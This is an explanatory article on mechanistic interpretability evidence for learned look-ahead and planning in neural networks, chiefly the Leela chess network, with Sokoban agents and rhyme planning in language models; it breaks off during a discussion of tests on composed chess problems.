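# Look-ahead and search inside trained neural networks: the mechanistic evidence

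## What would it mean for a network to plan, and how is it tested?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts bit by bit until the program does well at some task. People choose the task, the training examples or rewards, and the general layout of the network, but they do not specify how the trained network solves the task. For most networks, nobody knows in any detail how it does so.

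This gap in knowledge is most awkward for tasks that seem to require looking ahead. A conventional chess program looks ahead because somebody wrote a search procedure for it, which lists the possible moves, the replies, and the answers to those replies, scores the resulting positions, and picks the move that leads to the best one. Yet some neural networks play strong chess without such a procedure, choosing a move in a single run. Other networks solve the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, find routes through mazes and graphs, or write the second line of a rhyming couplet so that it leads naturally to the rhyme. Any of these networks might work out future steps internally before acting, or might instead rely on many rules of thumb about the present situation that usually give the same answers.

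Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out whether a network plans by examining its internal computation and intervening on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), sets two criteria for such work: it must engage with the model's internals, and it must support causal claims by intervening on them. Most of the difficulty in the planning literature comes from the second criterion and from disagreement over what should count as planning.

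### Inside a network

A network turns input numbers into output numbers through a series of stages called layers. The numbers the layers compute for a particular input are called activations, and one complete run from input to output is called a forward pass. Because the weights stay fixed after training while the activations change with the input, anything the network computes about a particular chess position or half-finished sentence must be in the activations.

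Most of the networks that researchers have examined for planning are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens and keeps a separate list of activations for each one. In a language model, a token is a word or part of a word. In Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine whose network can also play without the engine's external search, each of the 64 squares of the board is a token. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, worked with a version of this network ("Leela" from here on) that has 15 layers and holds 768 numbers for each square. Leaving out some rescaling, each layer of a transformer adds its results to the running list:

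*activations after the layer = activations before it + attention output + perceptron output*

The perceptron part transforms each token's list separately. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a weight for every token it may read from, then copies over a transformed mixture of their contents in proportion to the weights. Leela has 24 heads per layer, 360 in all. If the right knight move now depends on where a rook can land two moves later, some head probably has to carry information from the rook's future square to the knight's, so heads are a natural place to look for evidence of planning.

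In Leela, each square can use information from every other square, but a token in a language model can use only information from itself and earlier tokens, because later tokens do not exist yet when the model is writing. The model must therefore compute any information about an unwritten rhyme word from the existing text.

A recurrent network, by contrast, carries a state forward in time and applies the same weights to it again and again. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) analyzed one such network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) agent that plays Sokoban. It has three layers and performs three rounds of computation for every step it takes in the game. Each layer's state is an 8-by-8 grid, laid out like the board, with 32 numbers per square.

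Any look-ahead a transformer does in one forward pass has to fit into a fixed number of layers. A recurrent network can keep processing the same state, so extra rounds of computation before it must act (thinking steps) could in principle let it extend or correct a plan. Language models fall somewhere between the two. Each pass has a fixed depth, but the model runs a pass for every token it writes, and later passes can use activations from earlier ones.

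### Two options, four ways of choosing

Suppose an agent has to pick one of two options. Option A gains 3 points now and loses 5 later, for a total of −2. Option B loses 1 point now and gains 6 later, for a total of 5. The later payoffs do not appear in the input, so the agent would have to derive them from the current situation and the rules of the game, as a chess player has to.

A greedy rule compares only the immediate payoffs, 3 for A and −1 for B, and takes A. An agent that looks ahead along one line starts with the option that seems better at first glance, which is again A. It follows A one step further, finds that the total is −2, and takes B by default, without examining it. An agent that searches computes both totals and takes B because 5 is more than −2. A network that met this situation in training and stored the right answer also takes B, but it computes no totals.

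Search and memory therefore make the same choice for different reasons, and we can't tell from the choice alone which one produced it. Changing the situation helps a little. If B's later gain of 6 becomes a loss of 6, B's total becomes −7.

| Way of choosing | What the agent works out | Choice in the original case | Choice in the altered case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | Immediate payoffs only | A | A |
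| Look-ahead along one line | A comes to −2 | B | B |
| Search over both lines | Both totals | B | A |
| Memorised answer | Nothing | B | B, unless training covered this case too |

The altered case shows the weakness of looking along a single line, because the agent avoids a loss of 2 but incurs a loss of 7. It also seems to distinguish search from memory, but only if the network has never encountered the altered case, since a network that had stored the answers to both the original and altered cases would give the same answers as one that searches.

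The serious alternative to planning is usually a collection of general rules, such as "accept a small loss in situations that look like this", rather than a lookup table. Each new test case makes pure memorization less plausible, but general rules carry over to new cases quite well. Barez and colleagues make the broader point that two models whose outputs match on every input may still run on very different computations, one sound and the other a brittle shortcut.

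A network that searches, unlike one with a stored answer, has to represent the later payoffs or the totals internally, and changing that representation should change its choice. This difference is the basic reason to examine a network's internals, and the rest of the methodology is about avoiding mistaken conclusions when doing so.

### What counts as planning

Jenner and colleagues claim that the chess network Leela uses look-ahead, but they do not claim that it searches. By look-ahead, they mean that the network represents future moves along a line of play and that these representations affect its current move. Search would also require comparing several lines, which their experiments did not test for. In a 2024 post with the same title as the paper, Jenner describes how a network could look ahead without searching. It could consider a single promising line and, if that line turned out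 badly, use a rule of thumb to choose a safe-looking alternative. This is the agent in the second row of the table. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines, but had only anecdotal evidence of this and so claimed only look-ahead.

Bush and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Earlier definitions in reinforcement learning (training by reward) usually assumed that the agent had an explicit world model, a component that predicts how the environment will respond to an action. MuZero, for example, runs a tree search over such a model. The DRC agent has no such component, which is why the literature calls it model-free, so an older definition would have ruled out planning without any test. Bush and colleagues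 dropped the requirement for an explicit model but still require the agent to predict consequences.

Their three conditions don't require comparing alternatives. An agent that forms one plan, detects a flaw in it and repairs it meets all three, so planning in this sense does not imply search in Jenner's sense. Look-ahead does not imply planning either, because a network could represent its next few moves and act in line with them without ever judging whether they lead to a good outcome.

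Evaluation is the hardest of the three conditions to demonstrate. Researchers can look for a plan by trying to decode it from the network's representations, and they can test whether it influences action by altering those representations. To find evidence of evaluation, Bush and colleagues watch how the decoded plan changes as the agent computes, looking for signs that the agent avoids or improves bad plans. This evidence is qualitative, and a sceptic could explain some of the changes as the plan stabilising without being evaluated.

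Planning needs a different definition for language models, because text has no game board or score. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studies latent planning, which takes place in a model's activations and never appears in its written output. Under the paper's definition, a model plans in this way only if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions. The representation must cause the model to produce that word or concept at least two tokens later (forward planning), and to write a lead-in that suits it (backward planning). The paper's simplest example begins "Someone who handles financial records is", which is naturally followed by "an accountant". Both conditions hold if the model already represents *accountant* at the word "is", and this representation causes it to write "an" rather than "a", followed by "accountant".

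These conditions are strict because future words can often be predicted from a model's activations even when the model isn't planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A researcher could decode several upcoming numbers from its activations, though the model plans nothing. In their other example, a model given "The capital of Texas" writes "is" and then "Austin". It may well have a representation of Austin by the time it has read "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later, which would satisfy the forward condition. But the model would have written "is" whatever the capital was called, so the representation of Austin didn't affect that choice.

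*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two terms a little more loosely. It defines forward planning as creating representations at earlier positions that encode properties of later goal tokens, and backward planning as using those representations to generate the tokens in between. Successful planning is a separate, stricter notion, which requires that the representation cause the goal tokens and that the intermediate tokens make the goal more likely. If a model's planned rhyme changed the middle of the line without making that rhyme more likely, the model would be doing backward planning by this definition, but it would fail both the paper's test of success and Hanna and Ameisen's second condition.

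Some cases meet some of these definitions but not others. One example is the agent that follows option A, finds that it comes to −2 and abandons it. Jenner would call this look-ahead, and it meets all three of Bush's conditions. It fits neither of the two language-model definitions, because both tie a plan to the word it eventually produces, which excludes any plan that a model forms and then discards.

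Suppose a language model selects "rabbit" as its rhyme at the end of the first line and builds the second line towards it, and no other word is ever a candidate. Hanna and Ameisen would count this as latent planning, and Maar and colleagues would count it as successful planning. Jenner's definitions, if applied to text, would make it look-ahead but not search. It would not meet Bush's conditions unless researchers also found that the model evaluates where the line is heading.

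A weaker case is a model that holds the rhyme *sound* from the end of the first line but uses it only when choosing the last word of the second. Maar and colleagues could call that forward planning. It does not meet Hanna and Ameisen's definition of latent planning, and it is not look-ahead either, because no earlier step depends on the later one.

"Planning" therefore implies less about weighing consequences in a paper on poetry than in a paper on Sokoban. Readers who apply the Sokoban meaning to language models will overestimate what the evidence on those models supports.

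### Reading a network's activations

The most common tool for reading a network's activations is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from them. A linear probe scores each possible answer by multiplying the activations by learned weights and adding a constant. In the two-option game, researchers would record activations from many rounds, label each round with B's later payoff, train the probe on most of the rounds, and test it on the rest. If the probe does well on the test rounds, the activations contain information about the later payoff in an easily extracted form.

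Bush and colleagues probed each square of the Sokoban board for the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. With 32 activations per square, a probe for one square needs only 32 × 5 = 160 weights, so it has little capacity to work out the answer itself. On most squares the right answer is "never", so a useless probe that always gave that answer would still have high accuracy. The researchers therefore used the macro F1 score, which rates the probe on each of the five answers separately, counting both missed cases and false alarms, and then averages the five ratings.

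A high score still has an innocent explanation. The probe itself might have learned to solve the puzzle, using activations that contain little more than a copy of the board. Researchers need controls to rule this out, and the two that matter most here are simple:

- **Probes on the raw input.** Bush and colleagues trained identical probes on the board as the agent receives it, before any processing. If these had done as well as probes on the agent's state, the good scores would have shown nothing about what the agent had worked out. They did much worse.
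- **Probes on an untrained network.** Jenner and colleagues trained probes on a copy of Leela with random weights. Such a copy has the same layout and receives the same positions, so it passes plenty of information about the board along to a probe, but it has learned nothing about chess. Probes on the copy found the target square of a move two turns ahead 15% of the time, against 92% for probes on the real network.

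The evidence is the gap between the score and the control, because 92 per cent alone might reflect an easy question or an overpowered probe. Barez and colleagues describe a related check, proposed by Hewitt and Liang in 2019, in which researchers also train the probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. A flexible enough probe can do well even on random labels, and the subtraction reveals this. For the same reason, Barez and colleagues advise keeping probes as simple as possible.

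The logit lens is another reading tool, and it needs no training. At the end of a forward pass, a language model multiplies its last activations by a fixed matrix to get a score for every word in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to activations from a middle layer, which shows roughly what the model would have written had it stopped there. If "rabbit" scores highly halfway through the network when the next word due is "His", that is suggestive evidence of planning. However, the method assumes that middle layers store information in the same format as the last layer, and they may not. A refinement called the tuned lens learns to translate each layer's activations into that format. Because it learns to match the model's final output, it tends to skip the intermediate steps that researchers studying planning want to see.

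Probes and lenses both require the researcher to know roughly what to look for, or to settle for the model's own vocabulary. Sparse features are an attempt to let the categories come out of the network. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, so units make poor categories. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild a list of activations from a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. In the standard version, training minimises

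*(error in rebuilding the activations)² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the entries in the long list)*

where the constant λ sets how strongly training favours zeros. Each entry in the long list corresponds to a direction in the original activations, and this direction is the feature. Hanna and Ameisen use a close relative, the transcoder, which learns to predict what a perceptron block puts out from what goes into it, again by way of a sparse list. To name a feature, a researcher collects the texts on which it is most active and the words whose scores it raises. One that responds to accountancy and raises the score of "accountant" gets the obvious label.

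Feature labels make results look tidier than they are. The auxiliary network that extracts the features only approximates the original, and retraining it from a different random start can produce different features. Barez and colleagues also warn that many extracted features may play no causal part in the model's behaviour. A feature labelled "accountant" is a good candidate for a plan, but it is evidence of one only after an experiment shows that changing the feature changes the text.

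All of these decoding methods can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. A network can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe may also succeed by detecting something that is only correlated with the property of interest.

### Changing a network's activations

To show that a network *uses* some information, one has to alter the information and observe what happens to the output.

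Activation patching does this by mixing two runs. In the two-option game, the clean run would be the original case and the corrupted run the altered one, where B ends in a loss. The researcher runs the network on the clean case, but at one chosen place (one token in one layer, say) replaces the activations with those from the corrupted run, and then lets the forward pass continue as normal. The effect of the patch is

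*effect = (score in the clean run) − (score in the clean run with the patch)*

where the score might be the network's preference for B. If the preference collapses, the patched activations held information about the difference between the two cases, and the network needed it. Patching in the opposite direction, from the clean run into the corrupted one, asks whether that information is enough by itself to restore the choice.

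The method depends on a well-chosen pair of inputs. If the two chess positions differ greatly, almost every part of the network will matter and the result will mean very little. Jenner's post reports that this happened in an early attempt, which patched in activations from randomly chosen puzzles. To fix this, the team made many tiny changes to each position and kept the ones that strongly affected the full Leela network's preferred move but barely affected the output of a smaller, weaker version. A change that affects mainly the stronger network is more likely to involve something deeper than the position's surface features. However, this filter selects for whatever the stronger network does better, which could include sharper pattern recognition as well as look-ahead.

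Jenner and colleagues measure the effect of a patch in log-odds. If the network gives the correct move a probability *p*, then

*log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )*

In one patching experiment, the log-odds of the correct move fell by 1.88 on average. A fall of that size divides the odds by e^1.88, or about 6.55, whatever the starting probability. A probability of 50%, which corresponds to log-odds of 0, would fall to 1 / (1 + e^1.88), or about 13%. The same fall would take 90% to about 58%, but 99% only to about 94%. Log-odds therefore put positions where the network was nearly certain on the same scale as positions where it was much less certain. Hanna and Ameisen report changes in plain probability, and Maar and colleagues report the share of outputs that hit a target, so effect sizes can't be compared directly across the papers.

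Ablation is a cruder test, in which the researcher sets a component to zero, or to its average value, and measures how much the network's performance drops. A drop suggests that the component was necessary, but damaging a network almost anywhere can make it worse, so the drop should be compared with the effect of similar damage elsewhere. When Hanna and Ameisen zeroed the features they took to be plans, they also zeroed randomly chosen features active at the same point in the text, which occasionally hurt performance. They ran the opposite test too, multiplying the supposed planning features by five on examples the model had got wrong. Boosting random features did not improve performance, which makes an improvement from boosting the planning features much harder to dismiss as a side effect.

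If ablating a component leaves the network's output unchanged, that does not show the component was unused. Networks often store the same information in several places, and other components can take over when one is removed.

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations rather than removing something from them. To push a model from rhymes with "sick" to rhymes with "pain", Maar and colleagues take the average activations at the end of many lines that end in a "pain" rhyme, subtract the average for lines that end in a "sick" rhyme, and multiply the difference by 1.5. They add the result at a single token, such as the last word of the first line, and let the model continue without further changes. If the second line now tends to end in a "pain" rhyme, the activations at that token influence a word many tokens later.

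This shows forward planning in their sense. To test for successful backward planning, they check whether the words in between lead up to the rhyme. They take a finished second line, delete its last word, remove the first line, and have the model complete what is left. Nothing in the prompt now indicates that the line should rhyme. If the model still produces the original rhyme more often than chance, the middle of the line must have been leading to it. They estimate chance from how often the other rhyme sounds appear under the same conditions.

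Steering may create the behaviour instead of revealing it. Pushing strongly along one direction can affect several features at once, or reach the output by a route the model would not normally take. Barez and colleagues therefore treat successful steering as evidence of causal influence, but not as an explanation of the mechanism. If a model writes towards a word that steering has imposed, this shows that it *can* plan backwards from a goal, but measurements on unsteered text are needed to find out whether it sets such goals without intervention.

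A reader who replied to Jenner's post suspected that chess networks learn to recognise patterns that span several moves, rather than looking ahead, and none of these interventions fully rules this out. For instance, a knight move to g6 is often strong when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can move to the h-file. A network that had learned this pattern might represent the later rook move because it is part of the pattern. Probes would then find that information, and patching it could change the network's choice, even if the network never assessed the positions one after another, which is what the reader meant by looking ahead. The reader had started collecting positions with unintuitive solutions to distinguish the two explanations, but had paused the project for lack of time.

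## Does a chess network look ahead before it chooses a move?

Jenner and colleagues chose Leela for their 2024 experiments because it plays strong chess and because its open-source developers trained it to win games rather than to study planning. Earlier work had found learned reasoning procedures in small networks trained on simple artificial tasks.

The network has 109 million weights, about as many as the smallest GPT-2 language model. Its input marks which piece, if any, stands on each of the 64 squares, always from the side of the player to move. At the end of the forward pass, Leela scores a possible move using only the activations on the square the piece would leave and the square where it would land, called the move's target square. The researchers therefore had reason to look for information about later moves on those moves' own squares, where Leela might also store it.

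### What Leela learned from

In tournaments the network is one part of an engine that also runs Monte Carlo tree search. The search grows a tree of continuations. It uses the network's move probabilities to decide which branches to explore and the network's forecasts of the result to score the positions it reaches, and the engine then plays the move that the search visited most often. As Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), training pushes the network's probability for each move towards that move's share of the visits:

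*target for a move = visits to that move / visits to all moves from the position*

If a search made 800 visits and 720 of them went to a knight move, the target for the knight move would be 90%. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from searches guided by an earlier network. Such searches typically evaluate hundreds of positions for every move played (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026, *Chessformer*), and the network has to match their result in one pass. Look-ahead would help it do so, but so would knowing a very large number of patterns, and the training method does not obviously favour either.

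All the experiments below run Leela without its external search. It is weaker this way but still plays well. A bot that used only the move probabilities of a slightly smaller version reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above most amateurs and below the best humans. Sandmann and colleagues put the studied network on Lichess, with some randomness in its openings, and it reached between 2100 and 2300 depending on the time limit. It solves 88.6% of a standard set of 10,000 puzzles. Monroe and colleagues tested a newer Leela network with 191 million weights, which solves 93.5% of them. With search, engines of this newer design have won several tournaments against fields that included Stockfish, widely considered the strongest chess engine.

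Jenner's team made one change to the network, training it a little further until it played equally well from the current position alone. The original takes the last eight positions of the game as input, so the team would have had to invent a plausible history for every board they altered.

### Puzzles that a weak network fails

In the paper's main example, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6 (column g, row 6). The knight gives check, and Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. This takes the pawn off the h column, where it had been shielding the king, so White's rook can move from d4 to h4 and deliver checkmate. Counting each player's turn as one move, the rook move is the third, so a player who looks only as far as the second sees the loss of the knight but not the checkmate.

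The researchers wanted many positions like this one, where the reason for the first move lies further on. They started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and an annotated principal variation (the best line for both sides) at least three moves long. As a filter they used a much weaker network from the same project, with only 390,000 weights. A puzzle stayed in the set if it passed three tests:

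- The weak network gave no more than 10% to any of the moves that the solver has to find.
- Leela gave at least 50% to every one of those moves.
- The weak network gave at least 50% to the opponent's reply, so that there was one obvious continuation to look for.

About 22,500 puzzles, or one in forty, passed. The selection excluded puzzles that Leela got wrong because, when it picks a wrong move, nobody knows which of the many wrong lines to look for inside it. The results therefore describe hard tactical positions that Leela gets right, and the paper does not claim that Leela looks ahead everywhere. In an interview with Filan (2024), *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner guessed that some look-ahead always happens but often makes no difference, because simpler rules already give the answer.

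As a side effect, the filter favored puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. These make up 83% of the surviving puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, so the averages in this work largely reflect sacrifices and exchanges.

The weak network also helped choose the altered positions for activation patching. For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred variants by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving some other piece to an empty square. It kept a variant only if Leela's probability for the original best move fell below 10% while the weak network's log-odds for that move fell by no more than 0.2. It also discarded variants that made the position much better for the player, since those tend to work by making a better move available, such as capturing an undefended queen.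 From the remaining variants, it chose the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least. In the example, the altered position has a piece on h6, where it would stand between the rook on h4 and the king. This makes the knight sacrifice fail, but the reason only becomes apparent two moves later.

### The square where the third move lands

Using these pairs of positions, Jenner and colleagues patched one square in one layer at a time and recorded how far the log-odds of the correct move fell. In the example, patching h6 lowers the log-odds most in the early layers, as expected, because the two inputs differ at that square. In the late layers, patching g6 has the largest effect, also as expected, because Leela computes the final score of the knight move partly from that square. In the middle layers, the largest effect comes from patching h4, the square the rook will reach on the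 third move, although nothing about the network's input or output requires this.

The pattern holds across the dataset. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowers the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. For comparison, the researchers looked at the 61 or so squares in each puzzle that were neither altered nor the target of the first or third move, and picked the one where patching did the most damage. The average drop for those squares was 0.55, which would take 50% down to 37%. This is a demanding comparison because if Leela simply relied on whichever squares were tactically busy, the worst of the 61 should have mattered as much as the third move's target.

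Two parts of the result are hard to explain if Leela simply plays through the line. The target square of the second move, the opponent's, has no comparable effect even when it differs from the first move's, and neither do the squares that pieces leave. Jenner and colleagues don't know why. They suggest that the opponent's reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation, or that hiding the opponent's best reply from the network doesn't lower its rating of the first move.

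The effect also varies a lot between puzzles. Jenner told Filan that the effects are large where they occur, but that some puzzles show none. After inspecting these cases, he could explain many of them away, though he granted that this might not convince a reader. The average of 1.88 seems to be fair evidence that Leela often depends on the third move in such positions, but not a measure of how it handles each one.

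### Heads that link one move to another

If information about the rook's move is stored at h4 and the knight move's score is computed from g6, some attention head has to move that information from h4 to g6. The researchers therefore patched the output of each of the 360 heads in turn. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect.

An attention head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for each pair of a reading square and a square it reads from. In 29.8% of puzzles, L12H12's largest weight was the one with which the first move's target square reads from the third move's target square (g6 reading from h4 in the example). The researchers set only this weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log-odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The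 whole network has about 1.5 million attention weights, so such a large effect from removing one is hard to attribute to general disruption.

The paper describes this head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one. This timing agrees with the patching results, where the third move's square matters most around layers 10 and 11 and the first move's square matters most after layer 12. But "more than 10%" also means that the link's effect is below 1.5 in most puzzles, so Leela must usually move the information by other routes or choose its move on some other basis. In puzzles where the first and second moves land on different squares, zeroing the other 4,095 weights did more harm than zeroing the supposed link, which reverses the overall result. L12H12 is therefore good evidence of look-ahead in lines that begin with a capture on the first move's square, but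 poor evidence in other lines.

A second experiment on attention heads looked at what happens after the third move. Many heads in Leela have attention patterns that match how a piece moves. In a "knight head", for example, each square reads mostly from squares a knight's jump away. The researchers inspected the patterns by eye and found 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads. They hypothesized that Leela uses these heads partly to compute what a piece would do after reaching a future square.

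To test this, they blocked all information leaving the third move's target square, but only in the heads for the piece that makes that move. They left open the path back to the piece's starting square so that the network could still represent the move itself. For a rook going from d4 to h4, they cut everything leaving h4 through rook heads except what goes to d4. They used only puzzles whose principal variation continues beyond the third move, where there are further consequences to work out. In 60% of these, the log-odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Doing the same in heads for other pieces, or on a random square, had little effect.

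The 60% is not comparable with the 10% for L12H12, because this intervention removes many weights in two dozen or more heads, while the L12H12 intervention removes one weight in one head. It is also less specific, because piece-movement heads probably do plenty of work besides look-ahead, such as registering which pieces attack which, and blocking them may remove some of that too. The controls show that the piece and the square both matter, but they cannot show that all the lost information was about the future.

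### Reading off the third move

The L12H12 result suggested how to build a probe. An attention head decides how strongly one square should read from another by condensing the activations on each into a short list and comparing the two lists. Jenner and colleagues trained a probe of the same form to find the third move's target, given the first move's target t₁. It gives each square y a score:

*score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t₁) + c*

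Here h_y stands for the 768 activations on square y, and h_t₁ for those on the first move's target. U and V are learned matrices that condense 768 numbers to 32, the dot means multiplying the two short lists entry by entry and adding up, and c is a learned constant. The scores then become probabilities over all 64 squares z:

*Pr(third move lands on y) = e^score(y) / Σ_z e^score(z)*

Another probe, with the same design but separate weights, predicts which square the piece comes from. The researchers trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy for the target square rose through most of the network and peaked at 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% for the untrained copy.

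Jenner said in the interview that the probe alone would have left him worried about any claim about mechanism, and the team had little success using it to intervene on the network. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often made Leela play worse, but so did arbitrary changes. The team did not have a result in which adding a vector from the probe made Leela switch to a move they had chosen. The probe therefore shows that the third move can be decoded from Leela's activations, while the evidence that Leela uses it comes from the patching experiments and the attention heads.

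Sandmann and colleagues have since confirmed the main measurements. They applied the same criteria, obtained 23,601 solved puzzles, and found the same patterns, with a probe accuracy of 90%. They also found these patterns in puzzles where Leela's last layers override a correct solution, which complicates any claim that look-ahead decides the move.

A different method gives some independent support for look-ahead. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the attention and perceptron layers of a newer Leela network into sparse features. Without search, this network finds 97.0% of mates in two and 70.7% of mates in five. In a puzzle with the same knight sacrifice on g6 and the same mate on h4, the researchers found a cluster of features for rook attacks active on h4, and other features that passed this information to g6.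 They did not have to specify third moves as the target in advance, as they would with a probe. However, they traced only this one position, and they labelled the features themselves.

### Further ahead

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used the same tools on the same network to study the fifth and seventh moves of the principal variation, which are the player's third and fourth turns. The main new idea was to sort puzzles by where the pieces land. Each move gets a digit for its target square, and the squares are numbered in the order they first appear. The knight sacrifice is labeled 112 because the knight and then the pawn move to the first square, and the rook moves to a second. A line in which all three moves land on different squares is labeled 123.

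Leela does not use the same procedure on every group of puzzles. In the 112 group, patching L12H12 lowers the log-odds of the correct move by 0.73 on average, the largest effect of any head in any three-move group. No head has a strong effect in the 122 and 123 groups. In the 111 group, where all three moves land on one square, two heads in layer 11 matter more than L12H12.

Yet Cruz found some regularity across time. In any three successive moves that begin and end with the player's own, how much the third move's target square matters depends on which of the three target squares are the same. Ranking these patterns by how much the third square matters gives a similar order for moves 1 to 3 and moves 3 to 5.

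| Pattern | What happens | Effect of patching the last square | Example for the fifth move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAC | The opponent replies on the square the player just moved to, and the player then moves elsewhere | Strong | 11223 |
| ABC | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate | 11234 |
| ACC | The opponent moves elsewhere, and the player follows to that square | Weak | 11233 |

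L12H12 follows much the same rule. In 11223 puzzles it carries information from the fifth move's square to the first and third. This suggests that Leela has learned a way of connecting a move to its follow-up that works at more than one depth, rather than just a list of two-turn tricks. Cruz reports exceptions to the rule. In 12334 puzzles, for instance, the head links the third move to the first, although the rule predicts a link from the fifth. L12H12 matters most in lines that end in checkmate, and another head, L12H17, seems to do similar work in other lines.

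The headline result is that Leela looks "seven moves ahead", but the evidence looks solid only up to the fifth move. The seventh-move result rests on about 2,200 puzzles, which Cruz selected by looser standards because long puzzles are scarce. The weak network could give the first move a probability of up to 20%, and the opponent's replies no longer had to be obvious. Patching the seventh move's square has a small effect that varies between groups of puzzles, and the probe for that move does only slightly better than the same probe on a random network. Cruz calls the seventh move the likely limit of Leela's look-ahead.

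### More than one line

Jenner and colleagues tested look-ahead along a single line of play, which they list as a limitation. Cruz tried to find out whether Leela represents two lines, using puzzles in which Leela gives at least 30% probability to each of two first moves and at least 70% to each later move in both lines. The player's pieces had to land on four different squares, neither line could be a quick mate, and both lines had to remain playable in the altered position. About 600 of some four million Lichess puzzles qualified. The four groups that Cruz plots contain between 36 and 111 puzzles each.

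Call the two lines A and B. Patching the square of B's first move made A's first move more likely. This alone is weak evidence of look-ahead, because Leela's probabilities must add up to one, so any probability that B's move loses goes to other moves. But patching the square of B's *third* move often made A's first move more likely too, as we would expect if each candidate's score depended on its own follow-up. L12H12 appeared to handle the two lines separately, linking each third move to the first move of the same line.

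If that reading is right, Leela compares lines in a minimal sense, by working out a continuation for each of two candidate moves and playing the one that scores higher. But the changes were smaller than in the single-line experiments and did not appear in every group, and in at least half of the puzzles Leela was less evenly split between the two moves than the design intended. In some positions that Cruz composed by hand, with two different mates available, L12H12 also linked the third move of one line to the first move of the other, so the two lines were not cleanly separated.

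Two other findings also suggest look-ahead, but only weakly. Jenner described to Filan an unpublished trial on a few positions where either of two moves starts a winning mating attack. Interfering with one move left Leela's forecast of the result high, while interfering with both lowered it, as if the network needed only one of them. The team never found a way to run this on many puzzles. Lin and colleagues compared the 100 features that most influence Leela's first-choice move with the 100 that most influence its second choice, and found an overlap of only about 7%. They interpret this as parallel reasoning about the candidate moves. However, Leela scores every move from that move's own squares, so a network that judged each move by separate rules of thumb would probably show a low overlap too.

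### The missing algorithm

Nobody has yet specified the procedure Leela follows. Jenner described to Filan two possibilities that the experiments do not distinguish. Leela might start from a promising future move, such as a mate on h4, and search for a present move that prepares it. Or it might start from the moves available now, find a good follow-up to each, and evaluate them by the result. Either procedure would store the rook's move at the h4 square and send information from there to g6. Cruz is even more cautious and says the results cannot settle whether Leela is planning or matching very elaborate patterns.

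## Does the chess network calculate, and does its move follow the calculation?

*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (p.b., 2024), a LessWrong post, is the main source of the argument that Leela only matches elaborate patterns. p.b., a pseudonymous chess player, is the reader who raised this objection in reply to Jenner's post. The objection is only to the inference from "Leela represents the rook's later move" to "Leela looks ahead", not to any of the measurements.

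### How a pattern could pass for look-ahead

According to p.b., a network that had learned the knight sacrifice on g6 as a pattern would at first play it even where the combination doesn't quite work. With more training, it would learn exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the rook's check, or a black knight on g2 that guards h4.

On this view, pattern recognition and look-ahead use the same information, such as whether the rook can reach h4, but the network arrives at it differently. The difference would show when a defence is new. If no training game had featured a bishop blocking the check on h6, a network that relied on the pattern would sacrifice the knight anyway, while one that played through the moves would find the block.

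Jenner replied that he saw no clear boundary between a pattern and an algorithm. A network might learn about the blocking bishop only for a rook on h4, or more generally for any rook on the h-file, for any rook check, for bishop checks as well, or even for attacks that trap a queen instead of a king. He guessed that Leela was somewhere in the middle of this range, because the same attention heads seem to connect present and future moves in many kinds of position.

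For p.b., everything in that series is still pattern recognition, however broad. Calculation is the effortful process in which a human player makes moves in the mind one after another and looks at the resulting position. It can give near certainty about a combination that nobody has ever played. Almost every deep combination is new, because the number of possible positions grows so fast with depth.

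### A test on composed problems

Leela outputs probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, as well as a probability for each move, and p.b. saw that the two outputs could be compared. If Leela picks the first move of a mating combination because it has calculated the mate, it should also give a high probability of a win. If it picks the move because similar moves are often good, that probability could stay low.

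The test started with 193,704 problems from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. Composers try to make the first move hard to guess, and their positions look unlike those in ordinary games, so a network that generalises poorly should struggle. After removing problems with invented rules and checking the solutions with Stockfish, p.b. had 54,424 left. In many of these, White is winning easily and the hard part is finding the *fastest* mate, which Leela never trained to do. Keeping only problems with a single winning move left 1,895, of which 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves.

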